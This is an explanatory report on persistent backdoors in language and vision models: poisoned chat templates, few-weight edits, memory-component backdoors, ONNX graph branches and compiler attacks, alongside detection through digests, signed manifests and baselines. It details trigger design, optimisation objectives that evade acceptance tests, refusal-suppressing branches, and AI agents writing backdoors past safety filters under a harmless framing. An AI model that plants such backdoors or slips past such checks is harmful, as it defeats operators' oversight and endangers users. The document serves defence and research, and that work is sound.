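# Persistent backdoors in machine-learning models and inference pipelines, and their detection with integrity baselines

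## What a model server loads and what an integrity baseline records

A backdoor in a machine-learning system is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The trigger might be a phrase in a prompt or a particular date. Without it, the system behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor if the tester does not know the trigger. Some backdoors are also persistent, meaning that the attacker's change survives restarts, reloads or new versions of the model.

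An integrity baseline, one defence against persistent backdoors, is a trusted record of what should be running. It contains approved file fingerprints, settings and sometimes behaviour. An operator measures the live system and compares the result with the baseline. Any difference is called drift.

A backdoored system can behave very differently once triggered. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes experiments with a backdoor hidden in the chat template, a small program that ships with a language model and prepares its input. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly 95 to 96 percent of the time when either the altered template or the trigger was missing, but only 7 percent of the time when both were present. The weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, were the same throughout. A baseline that recorded only the weights would have shown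 no drift, so it matters what else a server loads.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru. The message goes to the serving code, the software that holds a model in memory and answers requests. Common examples are vLLM, SGLang, Ollama and llama.cpp. The serving code has already read a configuration that sets options including which model directory to open, how long an answer can be and how much randomness to allow. When the message arrives, the serving code collects the conversation so far, which usually includes standing instructions from the operator that the user never sees.

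A language model takes in a single run of text, so a chat template converts the conversation, with its separate speakers, into that form. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*, an explainer from a software project for running models locally, shows the same greeting formatted for two models, Gemma 4 and LFM2, with quite different markers around each speaker's turn. Templates become much more complicated when they also have to lay out tool descriptions, reasoning and images. They use Jinja, a templating language with conditions and loops, so they can treat one conversation differently from another.

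The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. If somebody swapped two entries in that vocabulary, the model would receive a different sentence from the one the user typed.

The integers then enter the model, where the weights and the computation graph determine the result. The weights are the numbers produced by training. A large model has billions of them, usually split across several files called shards. The computation graph specifies which operations to perform, in what order, and on which weights. An operator may also load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model for one task or customer. With LoRA, the most common type of adapter, a layer that used to multiply its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* multiplies it by *W* + *BA* instead, where *B* and *A* are two thin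 matrices from the adapter file. This changes what the layer computes without changing the file that holds *W*.

Short compiled programs called kernels, most of them supplied by libraries, do the arithmetic on an accelerator, typically a GPU. The accelerator works on a copy of the weights in its own memory, which may be represented differently from the weights in the file. The specification for ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, explicitly allows a runtime to represent the model differently in memory and to substitute its own implementation of an operation, usually an optimised kernel. The graph outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving code picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the graph again until "Lima" and whatever follows it are complete. The tokenizer turns the integers back into words.

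The model artifact is everything that ships as the model (weights, computation graph, tokenizer, chat template and configuration). The inference pipeline is the artifact together with the code, libraries and hardware that turn a request into an output. Developers can also attach their own code to the loading or the computation, for logging or debugging. This code, called an inference hook, can read or change whatever passes through it, and an attacker can use a hook in the same way.

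### What model files can carry besides numbers

The risk in a model file depends partly on its format. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, was for years the usual choice. A pickle file is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions may call functions. Python's documentation warns that the module is not secure and that malicious pickle data can execute arbitrary code while a program loads it. A malicious file can therefore compromise a victim who loads the model but never runs it.

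Hugging Face, the company that operates the largest public hub for sharing models, developed safetensors to remove this danger. *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a safetensors file as a header of at most 100 megabytes that lists the arrays of numbers, followed by the raw numbers, with nothing that can execute. It is now the default format on the hub. Hugging Face and two other organisations commissioned an outside security audit, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution but did find imprecisions in the specification. The format does not ensure that the numbers are trustworthy, so a safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights. The tokenizer and the chat template are normally stored in separate files.

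GGUF, the format of the ggml project and llama.cpp, is meant to put everything needed to load a model in one file: the weights, descriptive metadata, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template. A GGUF file can also hold just a LoRA adapter. It does not hold a computation graph, which the specification still lists as a future extension, so the serving program has to supply the graph based on the name of the architecture. Having the chat template in the same file is convenient for an integrity baseline, because one fingerprint covers it too. However, the numbers in a GGUF file may differ from those in the original because of quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, so the original publisher's fingerprint no longer applies to the converted file. The format has fields for recording where a model came from, but these are plain text that anyone who writes the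 file can fill in.

ONNX files store a model's graph along with its weights. Each operation is a node, and according to ONNX's *Introduction to the IR*, control-flow operators keep whole subgraphs inside a node, so the file can contain conditional logic. *ShadowLogic* (2025) used this to create a working backdoor in a language model by adding constants and control-flow nodes to its graph, without changing the weights or retraining.

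### Where an attacker can write

Operators are concerned here with attackers who have write access, meaning they can change files, packages or memory that the model server uses. Attackers can get this access in several places.

The model registry, the store from which servers fetch their models, is an attractive target. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a scenario in which an adversary obtains a registry's credentials and publishes a poisoned model under a movable label such as "latest". Every server that requests the latest version then fetches the poisoned one, without the adversary having to break into the server itself. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, notes in *AI Artifacts* that one malicious item in a registry may affect many systems that pull from it.

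An attacker may instead alter the copy on the server's disk or intercept it on the way there. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models as they load, includes both cases and a compromised hub in its threat model, and covers tampering at any point before the data reach GPU memory. It has to assume that the machines that sign and verify are sound. Other attacks violate that assumption. An attacker might change a dependency, which is a library that the serving code imports, or take over the release system that builds, signs and deploys new versions. Taking over the release system is perhaps the worst case for a defender because the malicious version then appears to be approved. Finally, an attacker may tamper with the running process by attaching to its memory or by changing an environment variable so that the server opens a different file.

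Changes at these positions last for different lengths of time. A change made only in accelerator memory disappears when the process restarts, unless the attacker has also planted something that reapplies it. A change to a weight file survives a restart but will probably be lost when the operator installs a new model. A tampered library can outlast several generations of models, because operators replace models and libraries on different schedules. MITRE's *Persistence* focuses more on how adversaries keep their access to a system across restarts and changed credentials, but it names manipulated models among the usual means.

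The most widely cited scheme for classifying these changes is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that its maintainers keep revising. The current wording of its entry on manipulating a model closely fits the idea of a backdoor, since it describes an altered artifact that may behave as expected in ordinary conditions and act maliciously only for selected inputs, contexts or deployment conditions. An earlier wording, in MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*, listed three methods, which were poisoning the weights, modifying the architecture and embedding malware. In July 2026 MITRE added a fourth, which covers the logic that constructs the prompt.

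| Way of manipulating the model | What the attacker changes | What a baseline must record to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Poison the model | Weights, by direct editing or further training | Every weight file, adapters included |
| Modify the architecture | The computation graph, for example by adding layers or a second network | The graph file, or the code that builds the graph |
| Embed malware | Code inside a model file that runs on loading, typically in a pickle | The file itself, and whatever the code goes on to alter |
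| Modify prompt-construction logic | Chat template, tokenizer settings, built-in instructions, tool-call formatting | Template, tokenizer and configuration |

MITRE rates embedded malware as "Realized" and the other three as "Demonstrated", one step lower on its maturity scale. MITRE added the fourth row late, which suggests that defenders only recently began to treat templates as part of the attack surface. The entry covers only the model artifact and its bundled components. A doctored library, a replaced kernel or an edit to memory after loading can have the same effect on users, so a baseline built from these four rows alone would omit much of the inference pipeline.

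### Digests, signatures and manifests

A baseline usually stores a digest of each file rather than a copy. A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest for any file, from a one-line template to a shard of several gigabytes.

The length matters because an attacker would like to find a malicious file with the same value as the good one. According to Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, this takes about 2^(*n*−1) attempts by brute force for a value of *n* bits. On a workstation of the time, finding a match for the 16-bit checksum of a Unix login program took 0.42 seconds, and finding one for a 32-bit checksum took four hours. They also used 130 workstations to look for a match to a 128-bit digest, and found none in several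 weeks and 17 million attempts. Cryptographers have since found shortcuts against some of the 128-bit functions of that period, which is one reason digests are longer today. At 256 bits, the formula gives 2^255 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Take a toy model of three files. The publisher computes a digest of each and writes the results into a list, the manifest. Suppose the template contains a test that inserts the operator's safety rules when a certain setting equals 1, and an attacker with access to the disk changes that 1 to a 0. A single byte is different. The file has the same name and the same length, and the attacker can reset its date. The operator then recomputes the digests (the values here are invented, and shortened):

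| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest measured on the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | 7c41…e2 | 7c41…e2 | match |
| tokenizer.json | 09bd…5a | 09bd…5a | match |
| template.txt | e83f…11 | 52a0…c7 | drift |

The new digest does not resemble the old one, so comparing them shows only that the template changed. Someone has to read the file to find out how much it changed and why.

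An attacker who can edit the template can probably also edit the manifest and write 52a0…c7 into it. The publisher therefore signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid one for the edited manifest. A verifier must first check the signature, then recompute every digest and compare it with the manifest, and refuse to load the model if either check fails. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in the memory components of language models, includes such a verifier. It also refuses to load a model if a listed file is missing or an unlisted one is present, since serving code may load any file it finds in the directory. In a test on a full production model, the verifier accepted the signed original, rejected the backdoored version, and identified exactly the six arrays of weights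 that the attack had altered.

A manifest protects only what it lists. If the manifest in the toy example had listed only weights.bin, the check would have passed. *BadEngram* describes an attack that leaves the model's memory table unchanged and alters only the weights that blend the table into the computation, so checking the table alone does not detect it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) makes the same point about templates and metadata, which developers often add or edit after the weights have been signed. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at inference time necessarily defeats the attack in that study, but such complete signing is rare on open model hubs, according to the study.

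A complete and valid manifest shows only that the bytes are the ones the key holder signed. It does not detect a model that was malicious when its publisher signed it, a compromise of the signing or build machinery, or a change in memory after the check, as *BadEngram* acknowledges of its own verifier. An independent party can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing digests. This does not work for trained models because, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, a training run has no canonical output. If an attacker controls the training cluster, nobody can expose the backdoored result by recomputing it. The weights also change at every training step, so there is no fixed file to compare during training. *AI Integrity* (2026) therefore recommends regular checks against reference digests for models in service, and treats verification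 during training as a problem for further research.

Administrators were checking live systems against such records before anyone did so for models. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford released Tripwire from Purdue University in November 1992, after a run of internet break-ins had left Unix administrators searching for backdoors. Administrators already kept checklists of file sizes, dates and owners, but an intruder with full privileges could alter a file without changing any of these. Tripwire recorded digests of a machine's files in a known good state, recomputed them on a schedule, often daily, and reported every file added, deleted or changed. Kim and Spafford advised keeping the record on read-only media, because an intruder who could rewrite it could hide changes to the files. They also found that files "change for many unforeseen reasons", and users counted the ability to update the record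 among the tool's most important features. Tripwire detected intruders, changes that administrators had made without telling anyone, and at least one failing disk.

A baseline still produces that mixture of findings. Drift shows that something has changed but not that an attack caused it, and an operator who updates models every week will see plenty of drift. The basic remedy is to record each authorised change in advance, with the digests it should produce, though this is harder than it sounds.

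Defenders disagree about where to put their effort. Some think operators should verify signed files before loading them, because so much tampering has to be done through a file. Others think operators should measure the running system, since it produces the answers users receive. They prefer to do this through attestation where possible. Attestation is a signed report, rooted in hardware, of what a machine has loaded. A third group favours auditing the model's behaviour and origin, because a backdoored model can also have a valid signature. Defenders disagree most about whether monitoring can distinguish a scheduled deployment from a suspicious change, and whether behaviour can change while the files stay the same.

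## How a backdoor is written into model weights

The chat-template attack described earlier did not change the weights. An attacker who can write to the weight files can instead put the backdoor in the weights and leave the template, configuration and serving code as they were. The older method, training the model on poisoned examples, changes nearly every weight. Several papers from the autumn of 2026 show that a much smaller edit can be enough, in one case a few thousand of a model's 2.8 billion weights.

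### Why ordinary answers barely change

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector until the model turns the final version into scores for the next token. Part of each layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons. In the gated design common in recent models, a neuron receives the vector *h* and adds

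*a*(*h*) · *d*, where *a*(*h*) = silu(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

Here *g*, *u* and *d* are the neuron's three lists of weights. The function silu(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)) acts as a soft switch. At *z* = −10 it gives about −0.0005, and at *z* = 10 it gives almost exactly 10. So the neuron can add almost nothing for one input and a lot for another, depending on its gate *g*. The list *d* determines which next tokens the addition favours.

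A backdoor can use this switch without anything in the file that looks like an "if" statement. If the gate score is strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger is present, the neuron acts only on triggered inputs. Its output then has to be just large enough for the attacker's token to outscore the others.

The attacker also needs neurons that the model can spare. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found many "dormant" neurons, which researchers can silence with little effect on the model's predictions. They measured the effect with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. If a model that gave two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent now gives them 89 and 11, the divergence is about 0.0005. If it gives them 50 percent each, the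 divergence is about 0.37. The last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, NVIDIA's model for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons, and silencing 128 of them produced a mean divergence below 0.001.

Zeng and colleagues also proved a bound. Suppose silencing the chosen neurons causes a mean divergence of κ on some set of ordinary inputs, and the vectors reaching the layer on triggered inputs are cleanly separable from those on the ordinary ones. Then, under some further technical conditions, an edit exists that produces the attacker's output and shifts the next-token probabilities on the ordinary inputs by at most √(κ/2) + ε on average, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. With κ = 0.001, √(κ/2) is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The separability assumption seems realistic, since simple classifiers could often tell triggered from ordinary contexts in the models the team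 tested. But the bound applies only to that set of ordinary inputs, so it doesn't limit the shift on other inputs a user might type.

### The objective in symbols

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, define a backdoor by two conditions. In slightly simplified notation, let *f* be the clean model, *f*′ the edited one, *x* an ordinary input, τ(*x*) the same input with the trigger added, and *t* the output the attacker wants. Then the attacker needs

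*f*′(τ(*x*)) = *t* and *f*′(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*)

An attacker who uses an optimiser has to turn these conditions into a single quantity to minimise. If *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities that the clean and edited models assign to outputs, the core of it is

*L* = E[ −log *p*′(*t* | τ(*x*)) ] + λ · E[ KL( *p*(· | *x*) ‖ *p*′(· | *x*) ) ]

where E means an average over examples. The first term shrinks as the edited model becomes more likely to produce the target on triggered inputs. The second is the KL divergence between the two models on ordinary inputs, and the number λ sets how much the attacker cares about it. *BadEngram* and Zeng and colleagues both use versions of this formula with extra penalties. *BadEngram*, for example, also penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs and large changes to the edited weights, while Zeng and colleagues penalise any activity of the edited neurons when the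 trigger is absent.

The second term can greatly reduce divergence on ordinary inputs. In one test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Zeng and colleagues first calculated the edit directly, which gave a mean divergence of 2.82 on those inputs. Refining the same few neurons with a formula of this kind cut the divergence to 0.0022. In some of their other tests, the refinement also lowered the success rate, so an attacker may have to choose between low divergence and a high success rate.

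The second term is also a problem for defenders because it closely resembles a common acceptance test, in which an operator runs the old and new versions of a model on the same prompts and looks for differences. The attacker has in effect already optimised the model to pass that test, so the operator has the best chance of finding a difference by using prompts unlike the attacker's.

### Earlier work on editing weights

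Researchers first developed precise weight edits to correct models. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method for changing a single fact that a language model recalls. According to Zeng and colleagues, ROME identifies the weights in the middle layers that carry the fact and adds a correction to them, calculated by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A backdoor has similar requirements, since one association has to change while everything else stays the same. In the same year Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin showed that an attacker could handcraft backdoors in image classifiers by editing weights directly, without poisoned data or retraining.

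A year later, the company Mithril Security publicly demonstrated how such an edit could spread. Its researchers made GPT-J-6B, an open language model, repeat one chosen falsehood, uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. In 2024, the BadEdit method treated backdoor insertion itself as a model-editing problem. These methods mostly changed a fact or a short answer. Work in 2026 targets models that act as agents and covers many more kinds of model.

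### How few weights an attacker needs

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried to insert backdoors into 18 models from 14 architecture families, with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters (individual weights). The method repeatedly adjusted the weights that would most increase the probability of the target text. The most striking result came from Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters. After 300 steps, which took 332 seconds, a triggered prompt made the model produce a short marker word. About 5,600 parameters had changed, or roughly 0.0002 percent of the total. All of them were in two arrays, one that turns input tokens into vectors and one that turns the final vector into scores. The edited model's predictions on a few reference prompts hardly changed.

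The attack worked unusually well on Phi-2. In the main series of runs, 8 of the 18 models produced the exact marker. Two more did so when Tanveer allowed larger changes at each step. Gemma-2-2B failed with one trigger and succeeded with three others, so a failed run is weak evidence that a model is resistant. Some runs were also incomplete. A reconstructed record shows no success on Gemma-4-31B, but Zeng and colleagues backdoored that model with a different method.

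The marker result is weak evidence of real harm. The attack counts as successful if the marker appears anywhere in one generated answer, and a stray word does no damage by itself. Tanveer states outright that the short marker does not demonstrate code execution. An attacker would more likely want the model to request an action, such as running a program, in the exact format that the surrounding software expects. Tanveer tried this harder target on ten models and got an exact result on three (GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B). Phi-2 did not produce one even after 10,000 steps. Whether a correctly formatted request has any effect depends on the software that reads it and the permissions the operator has granted.

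Zeng and colleagues come closer to a realistic attack because their target is an action that an agent could carry out. They use roughly one idle neuron for each token of the attacker's output. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they edited seven neurons using 23 examples, 7 with the trigger and 16 without. The edited model predicted the attacker's full output in at least 98.8 percent of triggered test sessions and in none of the more than 2,000 ordinary ones. With the full set of about 2,400 examples, the success rate rose slightly, to 99.7 percent for one of the two kinds of trigger they tested, and the divergence on ordinary inputs fell from 0.018 to 0.0022. The attack was less successful on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from Alibaba, where editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51 percent with 23 examples and 83.7 percent with the full set.

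Seven tokens may be all an attacker needs, because if an agent has permission to run commands, a short one can start a much longer program that the attacker keeps elsewhere. The damage then depends more on the agent's permissions than on the size of the edit. These success rates describe what the models predicted in recorded sessions, and Zeng and colleagues say that showing complete attacks would require testing triggered agents as they act freely. The edits also lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 46.6 to 42.1 percent. An operator might notice that drop or, with only 88 tasks, attribute it to chance.

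### A backdoor in a memory component

Some recent models have a memory component that stores learned values in very large lookup tables, which operators could easily leave out of a baseline. Developers use these tables to add capacity with little extra computation. Short runs of tokens in the text determine which rows the model fetches. If *e* is the fetched row, the memory component adds roughly α*We* to the token's vector, where *W* is a matrix of learned weights and α is a gate between 0 and 1. The rest of the model's weights are called the backbone.

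*BadEngram* (September 2026) examines whether a backdoor can be stored entirely in this component. Its attack divides the weights into a backbone θ_B and a memory θ_M, and minimises an objective like the one above while keeping the backbone unchanged (θ′_B = θ_B). The attack suits the component well because a trigger always fetches the same rows, whatever text surrounds it.

The first experiments used a small, purpose-built model with 14.2 million parameters that chose one of five tools. The backdoored model picked the attacker's tool 96.6 percent of the time when the trigger was present and 0.1 percent of the time on matched inputs without it. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6 percent. A second version of the attack left the lookup table unchanged and altered only the weights that fetch and blend its values, and it still worked 90.3 percent of the time.

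The model was small enough for the researchers to check how the backdoor worked. When they replaced the fetched values with clean ones, or closed the gate over the trigger, the success rate dropped to 0.32 percent or less, although the trigger was still in the backbone's input. When they copied the memory component's outputs from the backdoored model into a clean one, the rate returned to 96.6 percent. This is good evidence that the backdoor worked through the memory component and that the backbone did not need to take part.

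The second target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026 with a memory component of this type. The attack changed six arrays, or 0.019 percent of the parameters, and left both the backbone and the 51-billion-parameter table untouched. Its purpose was to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse:

| Model and condition | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
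|---|---|---|
| Clean, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Clean, trigger present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, trigger present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

HarmBench and AdvBench are public collections of harmful requests, and the attackers trained a separate version of the model for each. The success rates are far below those of the small model, and they are uncertain by several percentage points because there were so few requests. Without the trigger, however, the backdoored model was no more compliant than the clean one, so an operator who tested it with harmful requests would have found nothing wrong. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench version answered 84 percent correctly and the clean model 87 percent.

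### Agents that edit weights directly

The attacks described so far required someone who understood the model well enough to set up an optimisation. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a study from MIT (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026), showed that a language model could do much of this work. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by inspecting and changing its weights. They did not let Astra write a training loop. Astra found a fault that made the small model repeat itself and fixed it by editing 0.016 percent of the weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The researchers call this technique weight-space programming.

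*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) showed that a standard optimisation method could find a fix equivalent to Astra's in a few minutes rather than about eight hours, while changing an eighth as many weights. However, Barry knew what to optimise because Astra had already found the fault. An attacker who lacks the expertise to work out where to look gains most from an agent that can.

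Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested the malicious use under strict conditions. They gave five language models the weights of a target and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The editors could not run the target, see examples from its task or compute gradients. The targets were a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier called ResNet-18, and a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that sorts news articles by topic. Each cell below gives the success rate on triggered inputs, then the accuracy on ordinary ones:

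| Editor | Digit network | ResNet-18 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.6% / 95.0% | 1.3% / 92.0% | 0.9% / 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 90.5% | 100% / 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 83.5% | 0.9% / 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 85.8% | 0.9% / 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 69.5% | 3.5% / 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% / 95.0% | 1.3% / 91.6% | 1.0% / 94.8% |

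Only Astra succeeded on all three, changing 6, 83,407 and 119,300 parameters respectively. Larger edits did not reliably have larger effects. Tencent Hy4 changed more than 11 million of Qwen's parameters and achieved nothing, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the smallest successful edit to ResNet-18 and reduced its ordinary accuracy the most. Wang and colleagues don't have records of every attempt, so their results show that such edits are possible but not how often a new request would work. They also don't report how much money the attempts cost.

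Dabholkar and colleagues do give costs. They used agents running on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to put backdoors into five models that read images. Three screen images for unsafe content, and two answer questions about text in pictures. The trigger was a change to the image too faint for a person to see. The agents could not use gradients or training, but they had more help than the editors in Wang and colleagues' study because they could run the target on a small set of images and submit each attempt to a scoring server.

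The finished backdoors made the screening models pass unsafe images as safe 93 to 100 percent of the time and made the text-reading models produce the attacker's chosen answer 78 to 100 percent of the time. The weakest result came from a collection of scanned receipts, where long, narrow images distorted the output. Ordinary performance changed by 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents altered between 0.0003 and 0.023 percent of the weights, and each successful run cost roughly 10 to 30 dollars. The runs on the screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours.

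Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run and allowed the rest, perhaps partly because Dabholkar and colleagues had presented the task to the agents as harmless weight editing. Requests to sabotage a model are hard to filter in any case, because they can involve very similar steps to requests to repair one.

### What a defender could measure

All of these attacks change at least one weight file, unless the attacker edits the weights only in GPU memory. They make changes in different places, so an incomplete baseline could detect some of them and miss others.

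| Attack | Where the weights change | How much changes | A partial digest that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 edit (Tanveer) | First and last arrays | About 0.0002% of parameters | One that covers only the layers in between |
| Idle-neuron edit (Zeng and colleagues) | Last layer | Seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that layer | One that covers only earlier layers |
| *BadEngram* on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Six arrays that blend memory into the model | 0.019% of parameters | Backbone only, or memory table only |
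| Agent edits (Dabholkar and colleagues) | Varies by run; in one case the image-reading part | 0.0003% to 0.023% of parameters | Language part only, in that one case |
| Poisoned training (Wang and colleagues' comparison) | Almost everywhere | 99.84% of parameters | Almost none |

A digest of the complete file changes after an edit of any size, but an operator who checks only part of a model to save time is more likely to miss a small edit. If a check covered a random 1 percent of the digit network's parameters, the chance of missing all six of Astra's changes would be about 0.99^6, or 94 percent.

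How the memory is packaged also affects which file digests an attack changes. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps its memory weights in the same shards as the rest of the model, so *BadEngram* changes the digests of those shards even though the backbone is intact. Other designs let developers distribute the memory separately. An attacker could then replace the memory file while every backbone file still matched its digest, so a baseline would need entries for both the memory and the backbone, and a record that they belong together.

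If anything, the evidence suggests that a small difference in the weights is more suspicious than a large one. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on clean news articles, more than 99.99 percent of its parameters changed, whereas Astra's backdoor changed 0.02 percent. Zeng and colleagues suggest looking at the pattern of changes, since legitimate retraining tends to change many weights a little, while their own attack changes a few lists of weights a lot. Digests alone don't reveal this pattern, so operators have a reason to keep a trusted copy of the original weights alongside the manifest.

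Converting a model to lower precision sometimes removes a backdoor. Rounding Phi-2's weights to 8 bits removed Tanveer's exact marker. Dabholkar and colleagues converted six of their edited models to 4-bit and 8-bit precision. One backdoor survived both conversions and another survived the 4-bit one. The others mostly stopped working, usually along with much of the model's ordinary performance. If a backdoor in the original model survives conversion, the operator's baseline for the converted files will include it.

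## How a backdoor is placed in graphs, templates, hooks and dependencies

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour without altering any of the published weights. Researchers have built working backdoors in the computation graph, the compiler that turns the graph into machine code, the chat template and the code that loads a model. Real attackers have compromised libraries that models depend on, though mostly to steal passwords and keys.

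These positions give an attacker an advantage over editing weights, which requires tuning to keep ordinary answers close to the original. A backdoor made of program logic can stay inactive until the trigger appears, so an operator who compares the clean and backdoored versions on ordinary prompts would find no difference.

### A branch in the computation graph

HiddenLayer, a security company, designed the *ShadowLogic* attack on ONNX files to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when a prompt begins with a secret phrase. The attack builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its internal vectors.

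To find that direction, HiddenLayer's researchers ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and averaged the vectors at every layer. They chose the layer where the two averages, *b* and *h*, lay furthest apart, and calculated

*v* = α (*b* − *h*) / ‖*b* − *h*‖

where ‖*b* − *h*‖ is the distance between the averages and α sets the strength, usually between 1 and 3. They stored *v* in the graph as a constant and added a branch that checks the incoming tokens for the trigger. Without the trigger, each layer's output continues unchanged. With it, the graph uses *v* to alter the output of every layer, which weakens the refusal. The branch also leaves a marker in the model's short-term cache, because a model that writes one token at a time would otherwise lose track of the trigger after the first step.

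The unmodified models complied with none of the harmful test requests. With the backdoor and the trigger, Phi-3 mini complied with 62 percent of them and Llama 3.2 3B with 70 percent. Answers took about 5 milliseconds longer than the 400-millisecond baseline, too little for most performance monitors to detect. The researchers report that ordinary answers looked the same, but give no benchmark scores to support this. They also disguised the branch as a matrix multiplication, the most common operation in such a model, so a scanner that searches only for explicit "if" nodes could miss it.

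A graph backdoor can be hard to remove by accident. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, another HiddenLayer study, used a small image classifier that reports whether a person is in view. The trigger was a red square in the corner of the image, which made the classifier report that nobody was there. They compared a backdoor written as logic with one trained into the weights, and then fine-tuned both models on clean images, as a customer might:

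| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Logic backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Logic backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Trained backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Trained backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The trained backdoor appears to have disappeared after fine-tuning, since the first row shows that the original model missed about as many people as the fine-tuned one when the red square was present. Ring and Divyanshu say only that the backdoor lost more than half its effect. The logic backdoor survived because fine-tuning adjusts weights, and its trigger check contained none. It also survived conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and then to NVIDIA's TensorRT format, because a converter translates the attacker's operations along with the others.

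The result may not carry over fully to language models, and HiddenLayer's researchers did not test fine-tuning on theirs. The trigger check would probably survive fine-tuning for the same reason, but the vector *v* has to match how the model represents refusals, and fine-tuning could change that.

A digest of the graph would reveal the added branch. Comparing graph structure is particularly useful after fine-tuning, which changes the weights but should leave the list of operations the same. Optimisation tools complicate the comparison because they rewrite graphs to make them faster. In 2025 tests that *ShadowLogic* cites, Louloudakis and Rajan found that one such tool changed the accuracy of nearly 30 percent of the classification models they examined. An operator would therefore do better to compare the graph before optimisation and record the optimiser's output separately.

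### A compiler that adds the backdoor

Before many models are deployed, a compiler translates their graphs into machine code for a particular chip. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues did the same for machine-learning models in *ImpNet* (2022). They modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to add a trigger detector to a model during compilation.

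Let *f*(*x*) be the model's normal output for an input *x*, and *t* the output the attacker wants. The detector produces *d*, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The compiled model then returns

*d* · *t* + (1 − *d*) · *f*(*x*)

When *d* is 0, this equals *f*(*x*). The attack success rate was 100 percent for both images and text, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a sequence of ones and zeros, and the detector looks for a stretch of input where one token appears at every 1 and at no 0. For example, the words "and then left and came back and" match the sequence 1001001. In the text experiment, the pattern used seven "and"s with up to nine positions from one to the next, which allows 9^7 (about 4.8 million) combinations. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match,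 so a tester is very unlikely to come across it by chance. A defender who suspected this exact scheme could perhaps try all 4.8 million combinations on a small model. The image trigger, a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, has 2^300 possible versions, which is far too many to search.

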